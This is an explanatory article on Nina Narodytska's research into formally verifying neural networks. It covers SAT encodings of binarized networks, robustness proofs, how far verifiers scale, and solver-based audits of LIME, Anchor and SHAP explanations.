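# Nina Narodytska on what formal methods can and cannot guarantee about machine learning

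## Her stated position: proof is possible, and scale limits it

Nina Narodytska is a computer scientist who uses automated reasoning, the part of AI in which programs draw conclusions by logic, to prove properties of neural networks and other software. She is a staff researcher at VMware Research, now part of Broadcom, according to her biography in *Tutorials and Invited Talks* from FMCAD (Formal Methods in Computer-Aided Design), a conference on proving hardware and software correct. Before neural networks, she worked on constraint solving, the subject of her 2011 thesis at the University of New South Wales, and on SAT solvers, which decide whether a formula of true/false variables can be made true. dblp's *Nina Narodytska* also lists her as a co-editor of the 2024 proceedings of FMCAD and of the first International Symposium on AI Verification.

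Narodytska has said since 2018 that logic can prove facts about a neural network that no amount of testing could establish, and that the main obstacle is the network's size. Much of her work is joint, so it matters which statements are hers alone.

### What it means to verify a network

A trained network is a fixed function that takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and returns a label or other numbers. Testing runs that function on a sample of inputs. Formal verification uses mathematical or logical reasoning to prove that the function has a stated property for every input in a stated range. Even a tiny picture can have far more variants than testing could cover. If each of the 784 pixels in a 28-by-28 greyscale image may stay the same or move one shade up or down, that one image has up to about 10^374 variants.

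In *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018), a survey by Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, the statement of such a property has two parts, which the field borrowed from the verification of ordinary programs. A precondition, pre(x), describes the inputs in question. A postcondition, post(y), describes what the output must look like. For a network ν, the claim is then:

∀x ∀y: (pre(x) ∧ y = ν(x)) ⇒ post(y)

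In words, whenever x satisfies the precondition and y is the network's output for x, y satisfies the postcondition. The survey calls this property invariance. Suppose a network correctly labels a photograph as a bus. The precondition might be "x differs from this photograph by at most ε in every pixel", and the postcondition "the label is still 'bus'".

To check the claim, a verifier translates the network into constraints, one group for each neuron, adds the precondition and the *negation* of the postcondition, and passes everything to a solver. If the solver finds values that satisfy all the constraints, those values are a counterexample, a picture within the permitted distance of the original that the network labels as something other than a bus. If the solver proves that no such values exist, the property holds for every picture in the range. The solver may be a SAT solver, an SMT solver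 (which adds theories such as arithmetic to true/false logic) or a mixed-integer programming solver (which works on linear inequalities).

Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but a finding that none exists depends on the solver having made no mistake in a very long search. FMCAD's *Program for Tuesday, October 30th* (2018) includes a tutorial on this problem. The remedy is for solvers to write out a proof that a separate program can check, though the proof of one mathematical result took up about two petabytes even when compressed.

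A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it can prove or disprove every property it is given. Suppose a small network takes an input x between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons each pass x on unchanged, and the output is the difference between them. The output is always 0. A complete method takes into account that both neurons carry the same number, so it can prove that the output never exceeds 0.5. A faster method might record only that each neuron lies between 0 and 1, which shows only that the output lies between −1 and 1. That range is correct but too wide to prove the 0.5 limit, so the faster method is sound but not complete.

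Besides invariance, Leofante and colleagues found two other kinds of property in the literature. Invertibility concerns whether any permitted input produces a given output. Equivalence concerns whether two networks give the same answer, or answers within some tolerance, on every permitted input. A proof that no input leads to a certain output could help with debugging, and an equivalence proof would let an engineer replace a large network with a small one to save memory and energy. But the survey lists only two papers on invertibility and one on equivalence. Narodytska co-wrote one of the invertibility papers and was lead author of the equivalence paper.

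Most of the research concerned robustness, which is a form of invariance. A network is locally robust at a given input if no change to that input within a set limit changes the network's answer. It is globally robust if this holds around every valid input. In *Formal Analysis of Deep Binarized Neural Networks* (2018), a paper she wrote alone, Narodytska describes global robustness as hard to verify, and local robustness as much weaker but feasible to check for small realistic inputs. Her formal definition of global robustness also requires the network to output the *true* label for every valid input. In her set-up, the function that assigns true labels is unknown, so nobody can write down a global guarantee for pictures in full.

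### Her statements of 2018

That paper appeared in 2018 at IJCAI, a general AI conference, and describes the trade-off behind most of what she has said since. Some methods analyse a network from outside, for instance by fitting a simpler model to its behaviour. She writes that these scale to large networks but "fail to provide formal guarantees". The alternative is to encode the network exactly as a formula, which in principle allows any of its properties to be studied. She also lists what was missing: solvers built for networks, formal work on generative models, and the use of formal analysis to extract explanations of decisions. For generative models, she notes, it was not even clear which properties would be interesting.

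In August she spoke at a workshop on SAT solving in Oaxaca, Mexico. In her slides, *Formal Analysis of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2018), she concluded that scalability "remains the main issue" and that the field needs to look beyond robustness. By scalability she meant both the size of the network and the dimensionality of the perturbation, since every pixel that an attacker may alter adds another unknown to the search. She observed that most papers dealt with robustness and with classifiers, and she named equivalence, invertibility, generative networks and reinforcement learning as neglected areas. Her two conclusions are slightly in tension. The tools had made the most progress on robustness but could barely handle it even at modest sizes, so the field had an obvious reason to put off the rest.

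The October tutorial at FMCAD repeats the opening of the IJCAI paper almost word for word. In the abstract of *Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Narodytska calls it disturbing that people understand so little of how these networks reach decisions, and asks "whether we can trust decisions that neural networks make". She answers that one way to address this is to define the desired properties of a network and then verify them. This is a modest answer, since it leaves room for other ways and she claims only that a verified property "sheds light" on the function the network represents. It also replaces a question about trust with a narrower one about a property, so the answer is only as useful as the property chosen.

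### Five families of methods, as of January 2021

Her fullest comparison of the available techniques is in *Logic-Enabled Learning, Verification & Explanation of ML Models* (2021), an IJCAI tutorial by Ignatiev, Marques-Silva and colleagues. She gave Part 3, on robustness, where she sorts the methods by whether they take the trained network as it is or change how it is trained, and names a strength and a limitation of each.

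| Family | Changes training? | Strength | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete verification | No | Proves whether a property holds | Scale: up to about 2,000 neurons |
| Sound but incomplete verification | No | Proves that a property holds, but may return "do not know" | Scale: up to about 10,000 neurons |
| Adversarial training | Yes | Improves robustness in practice | No guarantee |
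| Certified training | Yes | Proves that a property holds, but may fail to certify a robust network | Loose bounds, lower accuracy, trouble with scale |
| Easier-to-verify networks | Yes | Makes the work of existing solvers easier | No guarantee that the network is robust |

The neuron counts are out of date, since later verifiers have handled larger networks, and they were probably a little old even in January 2021. The four papers she lists under sound and complete methods all date from 2017, and her figure is close to the 1,800 nodes that the 2018 survey reports for one of them.

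Incomplete methods can handle larger networks because they use the kind of shortcut that failed on the toy network, but with more refined shapes instead of simple ranges. They enclose all the permitted inputs in a region and push it through the network layer by layer, always rounding outwards so that the final region is certain to contain every possible output. If all of that region falls on the "bus" side of the decision, the property holds. If part of it falls on the other side, the network may really fail there, or the region may just be larger than the true set of outputs, and the method does not show which.

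Adversarial training uses gradients to search for the small change to each training picture that most increases the network's error, then updates the weights using the altered picture. This involves no proof. The search may miss the worst change, so the network gains resistance only to the attacks that someone tried. In the same tutorial, Narodytska points to work by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, who in 2018 broke a series of published defences that had looked sound in testing. Certified training replaces the search with a mathematical upper bound on the worst error, so lowering the bound also limits the real worst case. However, the bound can be far above the true worst error, and a network trained to satisfy it loses accuracy.

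Narodytska has contributed to the last family, which trains networks to be easy to verify. This training makes it quicker to determine whether a network is robust, but the answer may be that it isn't.

No row of the table combines a complete answer, a large network and full accuracy, and Narodytska did not claim in 2021 that one soon would. She closed her part by calling verification a very important tool for analysing networks and adding that smaller networks are useful in many practical applications. This is a reasonable case for using proof on embedded devices, but it does not extend to the largest models.

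### Whether computational hardness rules proof out

Turning networks into SAT formulas might look hopeless because SAT is NP-complete, which is a standard objection from complexity theory. A method guaranteed to solve every SAT formula in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the formula's length) would yield one for every other problem in the large class called NP. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which is still open.

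The four presenters of the 2021 tutorial, including Narodytska, answer the objection in their joint introduction: "NP-hardness does not mean impossible to solve!" NP-hardness concerns the worst formulas of each size, and the formulas that come up in practice may be very different. The presenters conclude that formal reasoning about machine-learning models is practically viable.

Theory has since advanced, but not in a way that helps anyone verify a network. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, every algorithm for 3-SAT, a restricted form of SAT, needs time of at least 2^(cn) on n variables, for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted it. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the exponent in the new algorithm's running time grows like n·log log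 n/√(log n), more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. The running time still grows much faster than any polynomial. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the refutation paper's parameters that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes any input that a computer could store.

Practical solvers are fast because they use a technique called conflict-driven clause learning. The solver guesses a value for one variable, works out which other values follow, and repeats this until it satisfies the formula or reaches a contradiction. From each contradiction it derives a new clause that records the cause and rules out the same dead end everywhere else in the search. Ignatiev and colleagues give the example of a puzzle in which 100 agents have to cross a game map of 1,039 points in as few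 steps as possible. The solver showed that the formula for 24 steps, which has 2,832,875 variables, has no solution, and then found a plan for 25 steps, where the formula has 2,946,190 variables. The whole run, from one step upwards, took less than 17 seconds of processor time. The presenters note that solvers in the early 1990s could manage a few hundred variables.

The example is impressive, but it proves less than the variable count suggests. According to the run's log, the solver finished the 24-step formula too quickly for the clock to register and took about four seconds on the 25-step one. Building the formulas presumably took most of the remaining time. So a formula with nearly three million variables can be easy to solve, and the presenters themselves caution that performance is "formula dependent".

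Neural networks tend to produce difficult formulas. Narodytska's main lesson in *Formal Analysis of Deep Binarized Neural Networks* was that even a medium-sized network with 784 inputs gives formulas that are hard for a SAT solver, although the networks were binarized, with weights and activations almost all +1 or −1. In Part 3 of the tutorial, she gives as a reason that a neuron's output is +1 exactly when enough of its inputs agree with its weights, so the solver can't infer the output until it has fixed many of those inputs. Clause learning depends on one guess settling many other variables, and here a guess tends to settle few. This obstacle comes from the network's design, which an engineer can change, rather than from the problem's complexity class.

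## First case: proving robustness in binarized neural networks

Besides building faster solvers, researchers can also make the networks themselves easier to verify, as Leofante and colleagues proposed in their 2018 survey. They wrote that the trend towards networks too large and complex to explain "should probably be reconsidered", at least where safety or security must hold in all expected working conditions. In those settings, they wanted verifiable networks that perform as well as before. There was some reason to think this possible, because machine-learning researchers had already found that many networks have far more parameters than they need, and had shrunk them with little loss of accuracy. Binarization is an extreme way to shrink a network.

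Narodytska and her co-authors tested the idea on binarized neural networks (BNNs). Almost every weight in a BNN is +1 or −1 and takes up a single bit, so these networks suit phones and embedded devices. They also suit a SAT solver, because a quantity with only two possible values can serve as a true/false variable.

### Turning a network into a formula

In *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (AAAI 2018), Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues showed how to translate a BNN into a SAT formula without approximation, so whatever the solver proves about the formula is true of the network.

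Consider one neuron with five inputs, the weights +1, −1, +1, +1 and −1, and no bias. It fires (outputs +1) when its weighted sum is at least zero:

x1 − x2 + x3 + x4 − x5 ≥ 0

Each term is +1 or −1. If k of the five terms are +1, the sum is k − (5 − k) = 2k − 5, which is at least zero exactly when k is 3 or more. The term −x2 is +1 when x2 is −1. Reading +1 as true and −1 as false therefore gives a purely logical rule, and the neuron fires exactly when at least three of these conditions hold:

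x1, not-x2, x3, x4, not-x5

Real BNNs also use batch normalization, which rescales each sum by decimal constants before the network takes its sign. This in effect moves the threshold to a decimal such as 2.3. But the sum is always a whole number, so "at least 2.3" means the same as "at least 3", and the translation can round the threshold without changing what the network does.

An ordinary SAT solver can't count natively, so the counting has to be written into the formula. The encoding adds variables r(i, j), each meaning "at least j of the first i conditions hold". Each r(i, j) is true if r(i−1, j) is true, or if condition i holds and r(i−1, j−1) is true. The neuron's output equals r(5, 3). This takes 5 × 3 = 15 extra variables. A neuron with 100 inputs and a threshold of 50 takes 5,000, and a layer of 100 such neurons takes half a million.

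The researchers tried the encoding on a network with 500 hidden neurons. They trained it on MNIST, a standard collection of small pictures of handwritten digits, and on two harder variants, one with rotated digits and one with digits over patches of other images. For each dataset, they took 200 pictures that the network labelled correctly and checked whether changing each pixel by at most 1, 3 or 5 shades out of 256 could produce a wrong label. The formulas averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses, and the solver had five minutes for each.

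On the two variants, they got furthest with a search that splits the formula in two. One half covers the permitted changes and the network's first block of neurons, and the other covers the rest of the network. The solver picks a change, computes the first block's outputs, and checks whether the rest of the network could then give a wrong label. If not, it identifies which of those outputs made a wrong label impossible and rules out every change that produces them. Once no changes are left, it has proved the picture robust.

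For digits over background images, this search settled 191 of the 200 pictures at one shade and proved 138 of them robust. At five shades it settled 116, proving only 4 robust and finding a counterexample for each of the other 112. These proofs were for a very small network and for changes that people can hardly see.

### Training a network to suit the solver

Two years later, Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *In Search for a SAT-friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture*, tried to shorten these formulas by changing how they trained the network. Zero weights shorten them a great deal. If the weights on x2 and x4 in the example above are zero, three terms remain, and the neuron fires when at least two of x1, x3 and not-x5 hold. The count then takes 6 extra variables instead of 15.

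During training, a program keeps a decimal version of each weight and rounds it to +1 or −1 for use in the network. The 2020 method uses ternary quantization, which rounds the weight to 0 instead if its absolute value is below a cutoff of 0.03 or 0.04. The researchers also tried L1 regularization, which pushes more weights towards zero by penalizing the sum of their absolute values.

Their other technique removes whole neurons from the search. The network first turns each pixel into +1 or −1 by comparing it with a threshold. If the threshold is 128 and a pixel has brightness 200, a change of five shades cannot flip it. If x1, x3 and x4 in the original five-input neuron are all true and fixed in this way, three conditions already hold, so the neuron fires whatever the values of x2 and x5. Its weighted sum can vary from +1 to +5 but is always positive. The encoder can therefore replace the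 neuron with a constant, and the solver no longer has to work out how the neuron's output depends on its inputs, which is the step that slows clause learning.

To get more neurons of this kind, the researchers adapted a method that Xiao and colleagues published in 2019 for ordinary networks. For each neuron, training estimates lb and ub, the lowest and highest values that the weighted sum can reach. It then adds −tanh(1 + lb·ub) to the error it minimises. The product lb·ub is positive when both bounds have the same sign, so training favours neurons whose sign cannot change. On average, this fixed about 40% of the signs.

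The test network had five layers and 623,000 weights. The datasets were MNIST, pictures of clothing (FASHION) and digits over background images (MNISTBG). The table compares ordinary binarized training with training that uses all three techniques together. The clause counts are averages for changes of up to five shades.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary BNN | Accuracy, new training | Non-zero weights left | Clauses |
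|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.5% | 95.2% | 20,000 | 33,000 |
| FASHION | 82.1% | 82.9% | 37,000 | 33,000 |
| MNISTBG | 74.3% | 80.0% | 34,000 | 28,000 |

For the ordinary networks, the attempt mostly ran out of memory or time and solved no problems. With the new training, the solver settled at least 95% of the problems within 100 seconds in every setting but one. It ran three to six times faster with stabilized signs than with zero weights alone. Narodytska's *Logic-based verification and explanation of NNs*, a set of undated slides from a talk at Waterloo, gives similar figures for a smaller network trained on MNISTBG. The number of weights fell from about 200,000 to 23,000 while accuracy rose from 73.0% to 76.6%, and she reports that the number of clauses fell from roughly 3 million to 50,000.

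Compared with other binarized networks, this comes close to the goal set out in the survey. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point on MNIST and rose on the other two datasets.

A trained network can also be checked for properties that nobody considered during training. The researchers estimated what share of the permitted changes to a picture would fool the network, using a program that estimates how many solutions a formula has. Among pictures where a change of up to five shades could fool the network, the share was about 5% for MNIST and 16% for MNISTBG. Such an estimate distinguishes a picture where only a few changes would fool the network from one where almost any change would, which a yes-or-no answer about robustness cannot do.

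### Jia and Rinard's faster verifier

In her part of the 2021 tutorial by Ignatiev and colleagues, Narodytska presented Jia and Rinard's *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) as the next advance and called its performance impressive. The two MIT researchers kept her general approach but changed the solver and the training.

Their solver stores each neuron's rule as a single item and keeps a running count of how many conditions are true and how many are false. In the five-input example, it sets the output to true as soon as three conditions are true, and to false as soon as three are false, without any extra variables. This change alone made verification more than a hundred times faster than with an unmodified solver.

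Jia and Rinard also found that ternary quantization left most of the zeros in the wrong place in convolutional networks. These networks apply the same small set of weights all over a picture, so each of those weights appears in many constraints. In one small MNIST network, 84% of the weights in the largest layer were zero, but only 16% of those in the first convolutional layer were. Jia and Rinard gave every weight a separate on/off switch, trained alongside the weight's sign. The overall share of zeros hardly changed, but the share in the first layer rose to 91%, and the average solving time fell from 756 seconds to 0.002 seconds.

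A further change to training reduces the number of conditions needed to determine a neuron's output. On a larger MNIST network, the average number fell from 148 to 2.7, and the average solving time fell from about 40 minutes to 5 milliseconds. Accuracy on unaltered images dropped from 98.9% to 96.3%.

Overall, Jia and Rinard verified BNNs between 338 and 2,441 times faster than the best exact verifier handled ordinary networks of the same design. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, verifying their larger BNN took 0.18 seconds per picture for changes of up to eight shades, compared with 422 seconds for the ordinary network.

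The CIFAR-10 results also show the drawbacks of binarization. When Jia and Rinard trained for changes of up to two shades, the larger BNN labelled 47% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 61% for the ordinary network. It was both correct and provably robust on 30% of pictures, compared with 41% for the ordinary network. At eight shades, the BNN was slightly ahead on provable robustness, with 23% against 20%, but both figures are poor. The results for digits and clothing gave fair support to the hope expressed in the survey that verification need not reduce effectiveness, but the results for photographs did not.

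BNNs do have one advantage in rigour, because their encoding uses whole numbers and so avoids rounding errors. Ordinary networks calculate with decimal numbers that the computer rounds at every step, and exact verifiers usually ignore the rounding. Jia and Rinard point out that an attacker can exploit this mismatch to fool a network that has passed verification.

### What the proofs cover

The best argument for all this effort is a comparison of testing and proof in Jia and Rinard's paper. They used a standard method to train a CIFAR-10 network to resist attacks, then attacked it with a gradient-based search. The network still gave the right answer on 22.8% of the test pictures, but the exact verifier showed that it was robust on only 11.1%. Without the verifier, the researchers could not have known that for about half of the pictures that seemed robust, the search had missed a weakness that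 existed.

However, a network that is easy to verify may be easy to fool, as Narodytska acknowledged in the tutorial. In the 2020 experiments on MNIST, with changes of up to five shades, attacks succeeded on 13 of 100 pictures for the network trained with zero weights and L1 regularization. When the researchers added sign stabilization, the change that helped the solver most consistently, the number rose to 43. This did not happen on every dataset, and the researchers describe the results as mixed, but an engineer still has to train for robustness separately. Jia and Rinard did so by generating attacks during training and, in the last stages, using the verifier to find attacks that the gradient search had missed.

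Each proof is also narrow, because it establishes only local robustness. A proof for five shades does not cover six, and it does not cover the next picture the camera takes. Rotating a digit or shifting it by a few pixels can change many pixels by a large amount, so the proof does not cover those changes either. For a whole network, the researchers can report the share of a test set on which the proof succeeds. That share is a statistic about a sample, although each individual result is certain.

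The most serious objection is that small binarized networks are not the models that dominate AI. Narodytska replies that smaller networks have many practical uses, and she has helped to verify a network used for something other than image recognition. *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers* (Wu, Barrett and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, examines Decima, a neural network that decides which job a computing cluster should run next. The paper reports 298 checks of whether a user could get a job chosen sooner by overstating its size, with 257 proofs that the user could not and 20 cases where the user could. Decima is not a BNN, and each proof again holds only for one starting set of jobs.

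The designers can use the 20 counterexamples to adjust the training, which matters because a cheating user could delay everyone else on a cluster. But even a small network may be hard to verify. Decima is a graph neural network, which takes a set of linked items as input. Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues (2026) proved that verifying low-precision graph neural networks is (co)NEXPTIME-complete if they include a step that pools information from the whole graph. In the worst case, this problem is harder than SAT. Wu and colleagues kept verification manageable by fixing the graph in every check.

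### How large a network verifiers can handle now

Verifiers have improved a good deal since Narodytska's 2021 comparison. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes a contest between seven tools on 25 sets of problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, encloses the possible outputs in a region, as incomplete methods do. If the region is too large to settle the question, the tool splits the problem into cases and computes a tighter region for each. NeuralSAT, which came second, combines bounds of this kind with the clause learning that SAT solvers use.

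The contest gives a fair idea of what the field now attempts:

| Networks in the 2025 contest | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with sign activations, as in BNNs | 905,000 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 |
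| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 |

The table lists the sizes of the networks used in the contest, but a network's inclusion does not mean that any tool solved all of its problems. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow a change to only one pixel. The parameter count can also be a misleading guide to difficulty, because a network with 67 million parameters and two inputs may be much easier to verify than a far smaller one with thousands of inputs. This fits Narodytska's 2018 remark that scale includes the number of things an attacker can change.

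None of the 25 problem sets involves a large language model. The closest in design are the vision transformers, which use the same attention mechanism. Because transformers are so difficult to verify, this benchmark uses small ones, with two or three layers and three attention heads each. These models label only about 60% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Large language models have billions of parameters, more than 10,000 times as many as these transformers. One tool in the contest, NNV, has a method that works better on larger networks, but it gives a statistical guarantee instead of a proof.

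## Second case: checking whether explanations are correct

In the paper she wrote alone in 2018, Narodytska listed explanations of decisions among the things formal analysis had yet to provide. Later that year, she, Alexey Ignatiev and Joao Marques-Silva published a way to produce them with the same kinds of solver that prove robustness. The method also let them test the explanations that popular tools give. The work on explanations is joint, and Ignatiev taught that part of the 2021 tutorial, so the claims are the group's.

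### Explanations that guarantee the prediction

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, treat an explanation as a set of facts about the input that is enough to force the model's prediction. Let M be the model, written as constraints, and π its prediction for a given input. An *abductive explanation* is a set E of that input's feature values such that

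E ∧ M ⊨ π

and no smaller part of E will do. The symbol ⊨ means "entails". Every input that has the values in E gets the prediction π, whatever its other features are.

To find such a set, a program starts with all the feature values of the input. It frees one feature and has a solver search for an input that matches the remaining values but gets a different prediction. The program permanently drops the feature if the solver proves that no such input exists, and keeps it if the solver finds one. The program goes through the features once, so an input with 20 features takes 20 solver calls. Each call is a verification problem like those in the robustness work, except that a freed feature may take any value instead of moving by only a few shades.

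Suppose a model answers "yes" when x1 ∧ (x2 ∨ x3) is true, and the input is (1, 1, 1). If the program frees x1, the solver finds (0, 1, 1), where the answer is "no", so the program keeps x1. With x1 and x3 held at 1, the answer is always "yes", so the program drops x2. If it then frees x3, the solver finds (1, 0, 0), where the answer is "no", so it keeps x3. The resulting explanation is {x1, x3}. If the program had tried x3 before x2, it would have ended with {x1, x2}, which is equally correct.

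A *contrastive explanation* answers "why not something else?" It is a minimal set of features whose values can be changed to flip the prediction. Here the contrastive explanations are {x1} and {x2, x3}. Each abductive explanation is a minimal set that shares a feature with every contrastive explanation, and vice versa.

The first experiments used small neural networks, with one hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 neurons, and most of the datasets had between 9 and 32 features. A mixed-integer solver usually found an explanation in less than a second. The explanations kept about 60% of the features on average, and for some inputs the program could not drop any. The best results came from voting records in the US House of Representatives. Four separately trained networks all classified one member as a Republican, and between three and five of the member's 16 votes were enough to guarantee that answer.

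Images were much harder to explain. For networks that told two handwritten digits apart, an explanation took 53 seconds on average and kept about 500 of the 784 pixels (64%). The SMT solvers failed to explain any image within an hour.

### The audit of LIME, Anchor and SHAP

Most people who want an explanation use a faster tool that doesn't prove its explanations are correct. LIME makes many small changes to an input, records the model's answers and fits a simple weighted formula to them. SHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the features. Anchor looks for an if-then rule that holds for most of the inputs it samples. In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) checked how often the features that LIME and Anchor pick out guarantee the prediction.

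The researchers used boosted trees, a common kind of model for tabular data. Each class has its own set of small decision trees, each tree adds a number to the class's score, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. The researchers wrote each path through a tree as a constraint. They could then fix the features in an explanation and have a solver look for any input with those features that the model puts in another class, since one such input disproves the explanation.

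The example is a tiny model that sorts animals, with one tree per class. Anchor used four features to explain why the model classifies a pit viper as a reptile, among them that the animal has no hair, gives no milk and has no fins. But a toad in the same dataset matches all four, and the model classifies it as an amphibian. The amphibian tree tests only for a tail, which Anchor's rule leaves out. Without a tail, the amphibian score is 0.0079, while the toad's reptile score is −0.0445 because toads are not venomous. The solver-based tool gave six features instead: no feathers, no milk, no fins, no legs, a backbone and a tail. The tail lowers the amphibian score to −0.0547, below the lowest score the reptile class can get, and the other five features rule out the other classes in the same way.

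The full audit covered five public datasets, with 50 trees per class. The joint introduction to the 2021 tutorial by Ignatiev and colleagues repeats the results and adds SHAP. The last two columns below give average sizes from the 2019 paper.

| Dataset and what the model predicts | Incorrect, LIME | Incorrect, Anchor | Incorrect, SHAP | Features in Anchor's explanation | Features in a correct one |
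|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult (income above $50,000) | 61.3% | 80.5% | 70.7% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| lending (loan turns out bad) | 24.0% | 3.0% | 17.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| recidivism (released prisoner reoffends) | 94.1% | 99.4% | 85.9% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| compas (defendant reoffends) | 71.9% | 84.4% | 60.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| german (bad credit risk) | 85.3% | 99.7% | 63.0% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

Differences in explanation size account for much of the spread in Anchor's results. On lending, one or two features are usually enough to guarantee the prediction, and Anchor finds them. On german, a guarantee takes nine features on average, and Anchor gives about two. Size cannot explain all the errors, though, because the researchers gave LIME the number of features in a correct explanation and it still mostly chose the wrong ones.

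### Whether the test is fair

LIME and SHAP give importance scores, but a high score doesn't guarantee that the feature determines the prediction. To run the audit, the researchers had to convert the scores into a set of features. They also concede that it is "not surprising" for an explanation built from nearby inputs to fail somewhere in the whole input space.

They reply that people use explanations to understand how a model behaves, so an explanation has to reflect what the model does. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, gives the example of an explanation that fits both a loan the bank refused and a loan it approved. This argument is convincing when someone will take the explanation as a reason. An applicant who hears that the refusal was due to income and age will assume that the bank refuses everyone with that income and age. But a single counterexample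 among all possible inputs is enough for an explanation to fail, so 99.7% should not be read as an error rate.

Narodytska and four co-authors addressed this in another 2019 paper, for the SAT conference, by using approximate model counting to estimate the share of matching inputs for which an Anchor explanation holds. The yes-or-no audit fails both an explanation that holds for 98% of these inputs, which is a useful rule of thumb, and one that holds for 55%, which is close to worthless. Approximate model counting was later used to estimate how many changes to a picture would fool a binarized network.

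A second complaint is that some counterexamples could never occur. The toad is a real animal, but a solver can also return a husband who has never married. Yu, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2022) dealt with this in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* by giving the solver background knowledge. For each feature, their program looks for short if-then rules that hold without exception in the training data, such as "if the relationship is husband, the status is married". The solver then considers only inputs that obey these rules. The rules were about 99% accurate on average on data the program had not seen.

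The effect on the audit was large. The table shows the average share of *correct* explanations across 62 datasets, many of them variants of one another.

| Explainer | Boosted trees, no rules | Boosted trees, with rules | Binarized networks, no rules | Binarized networks, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 38% | 61% | 8% | 48% |
| SHAP | 73% | 94% | 59% | 95% |
| Anchor | 14% | 73% | 7% | 70% |

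The critics had a point, because most of Anchor's and SHAP's failures depended on combinations of features that the data rule out. SHAP does rather well in the second test, and the alarming figures of 2019 should carry less weight than they did. LIME and Anchor still fail often enough to matter to someone whose loan depends on the answer.

The rules also weaken the proof, because a rule that held for every past applicant may not hold for the next one, and then the guarantee no longer applies. Yu and colleagues' program can list the rules each explanation depends on, so a person can at least reject a bad rule.

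### Length and usefulness

Background knowledge makes abductive explanations shorter, because a feature can be left out if that knowledge already fixes its value. For binarized networks trained on the adult data, the average size of the smallest explanation fell from 7.5 features to 3, which is few enough for a person to consider together. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, cite psychological evidence that people can handle only four or five interacting variables at once, and call abductive explanations "frequently too large to be practical".

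Another way to shorten them is to accept less than certainty. A probabilistic abductive explanation is a set of features S that keeps the prediction the same with probability at least δ when the other features vary at random:

Pr( f(z) = f(x) | z agrees with x on S ) ≥ δ

Here f is the model, x is the input and z is a random input. Setting δ to 1 gives the exact definition, at least when every input has some chance of occurring. In the toy model, suppose x2 and x3 are each 0 or 1 with equal chance. If x1 is 1, the answer is "yes" in three cases out of four, so {x1} alone is an explanation for any δ up to 0.75. Narodytska co-authored a 2023 paper on computing such explanations.

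Probabilistic explanations are harder to compute than exact ones. Take the input (1, 1, 0), for which the toy model also answers "yes". Fixing x1 gives a probability of 0.75, but adding x3 to the explanation lowers it to 0.5, because x3 is now 0 and everything depends on x2. This breaks the simple procedure of dropping one feature at a time, which relies on every smaller set inside a failing set also failing. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, note that finding a minimal probabilistic explanation is NP-hard even for a decision tree, where finding an exact one takes only polynomial time. The probability also depends on the distribution of the other features, which someone has to choose.

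A short, correct explanation can still be unhelpful. In the 2018 experiments on digits, the program checked which pixels it could drop, starting from the top left corner and moving down, so it removed the top of the picture and kept the bottom. Ignatiev and colleagues acknowledged that this result is logically perfect but "may not satisfy some users". Starting from the edges and working inwards gave a more natural picture. Both explanations were minimal and correct, so logic gives no reason to prefer either, and a person has to choose the order.

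Pixels may be the wrong units for explaining how a model classifies images. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) replace them with concepts such as "harbour" or "forest", which they locate as directions in the network's internal representation. An explanation is then a minimal set of concepts that preserves the prediction when a program erases all the others. For some pictures of ships, "harbour" was enough. This is more informative than a list of 500 pixels because it suggests that the model relies on the ship's surroundings. The method also works on standard image classifiers such as ResNet18 and VGG19. But the guarantee covers only what happens when concepts on a chosen list are erased, and erasing one concept can disturb others. To avoid checking every combination, the researchers also assume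 that if the model keeps its original prediction with some concepts erased, restoring one of them never changes that prediction. They support this assumption with experiments but do not prove it.

### How far formal explanation scales

Exact explanation of individual pixels has also scaled well beyond 20 neurons. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) worked with an image network with about 230,000 activations and 17 million weights. They made several changes to save time, such as reusing the case splits from one solver call in the next, because consecutive calls differ by only about a pixel.

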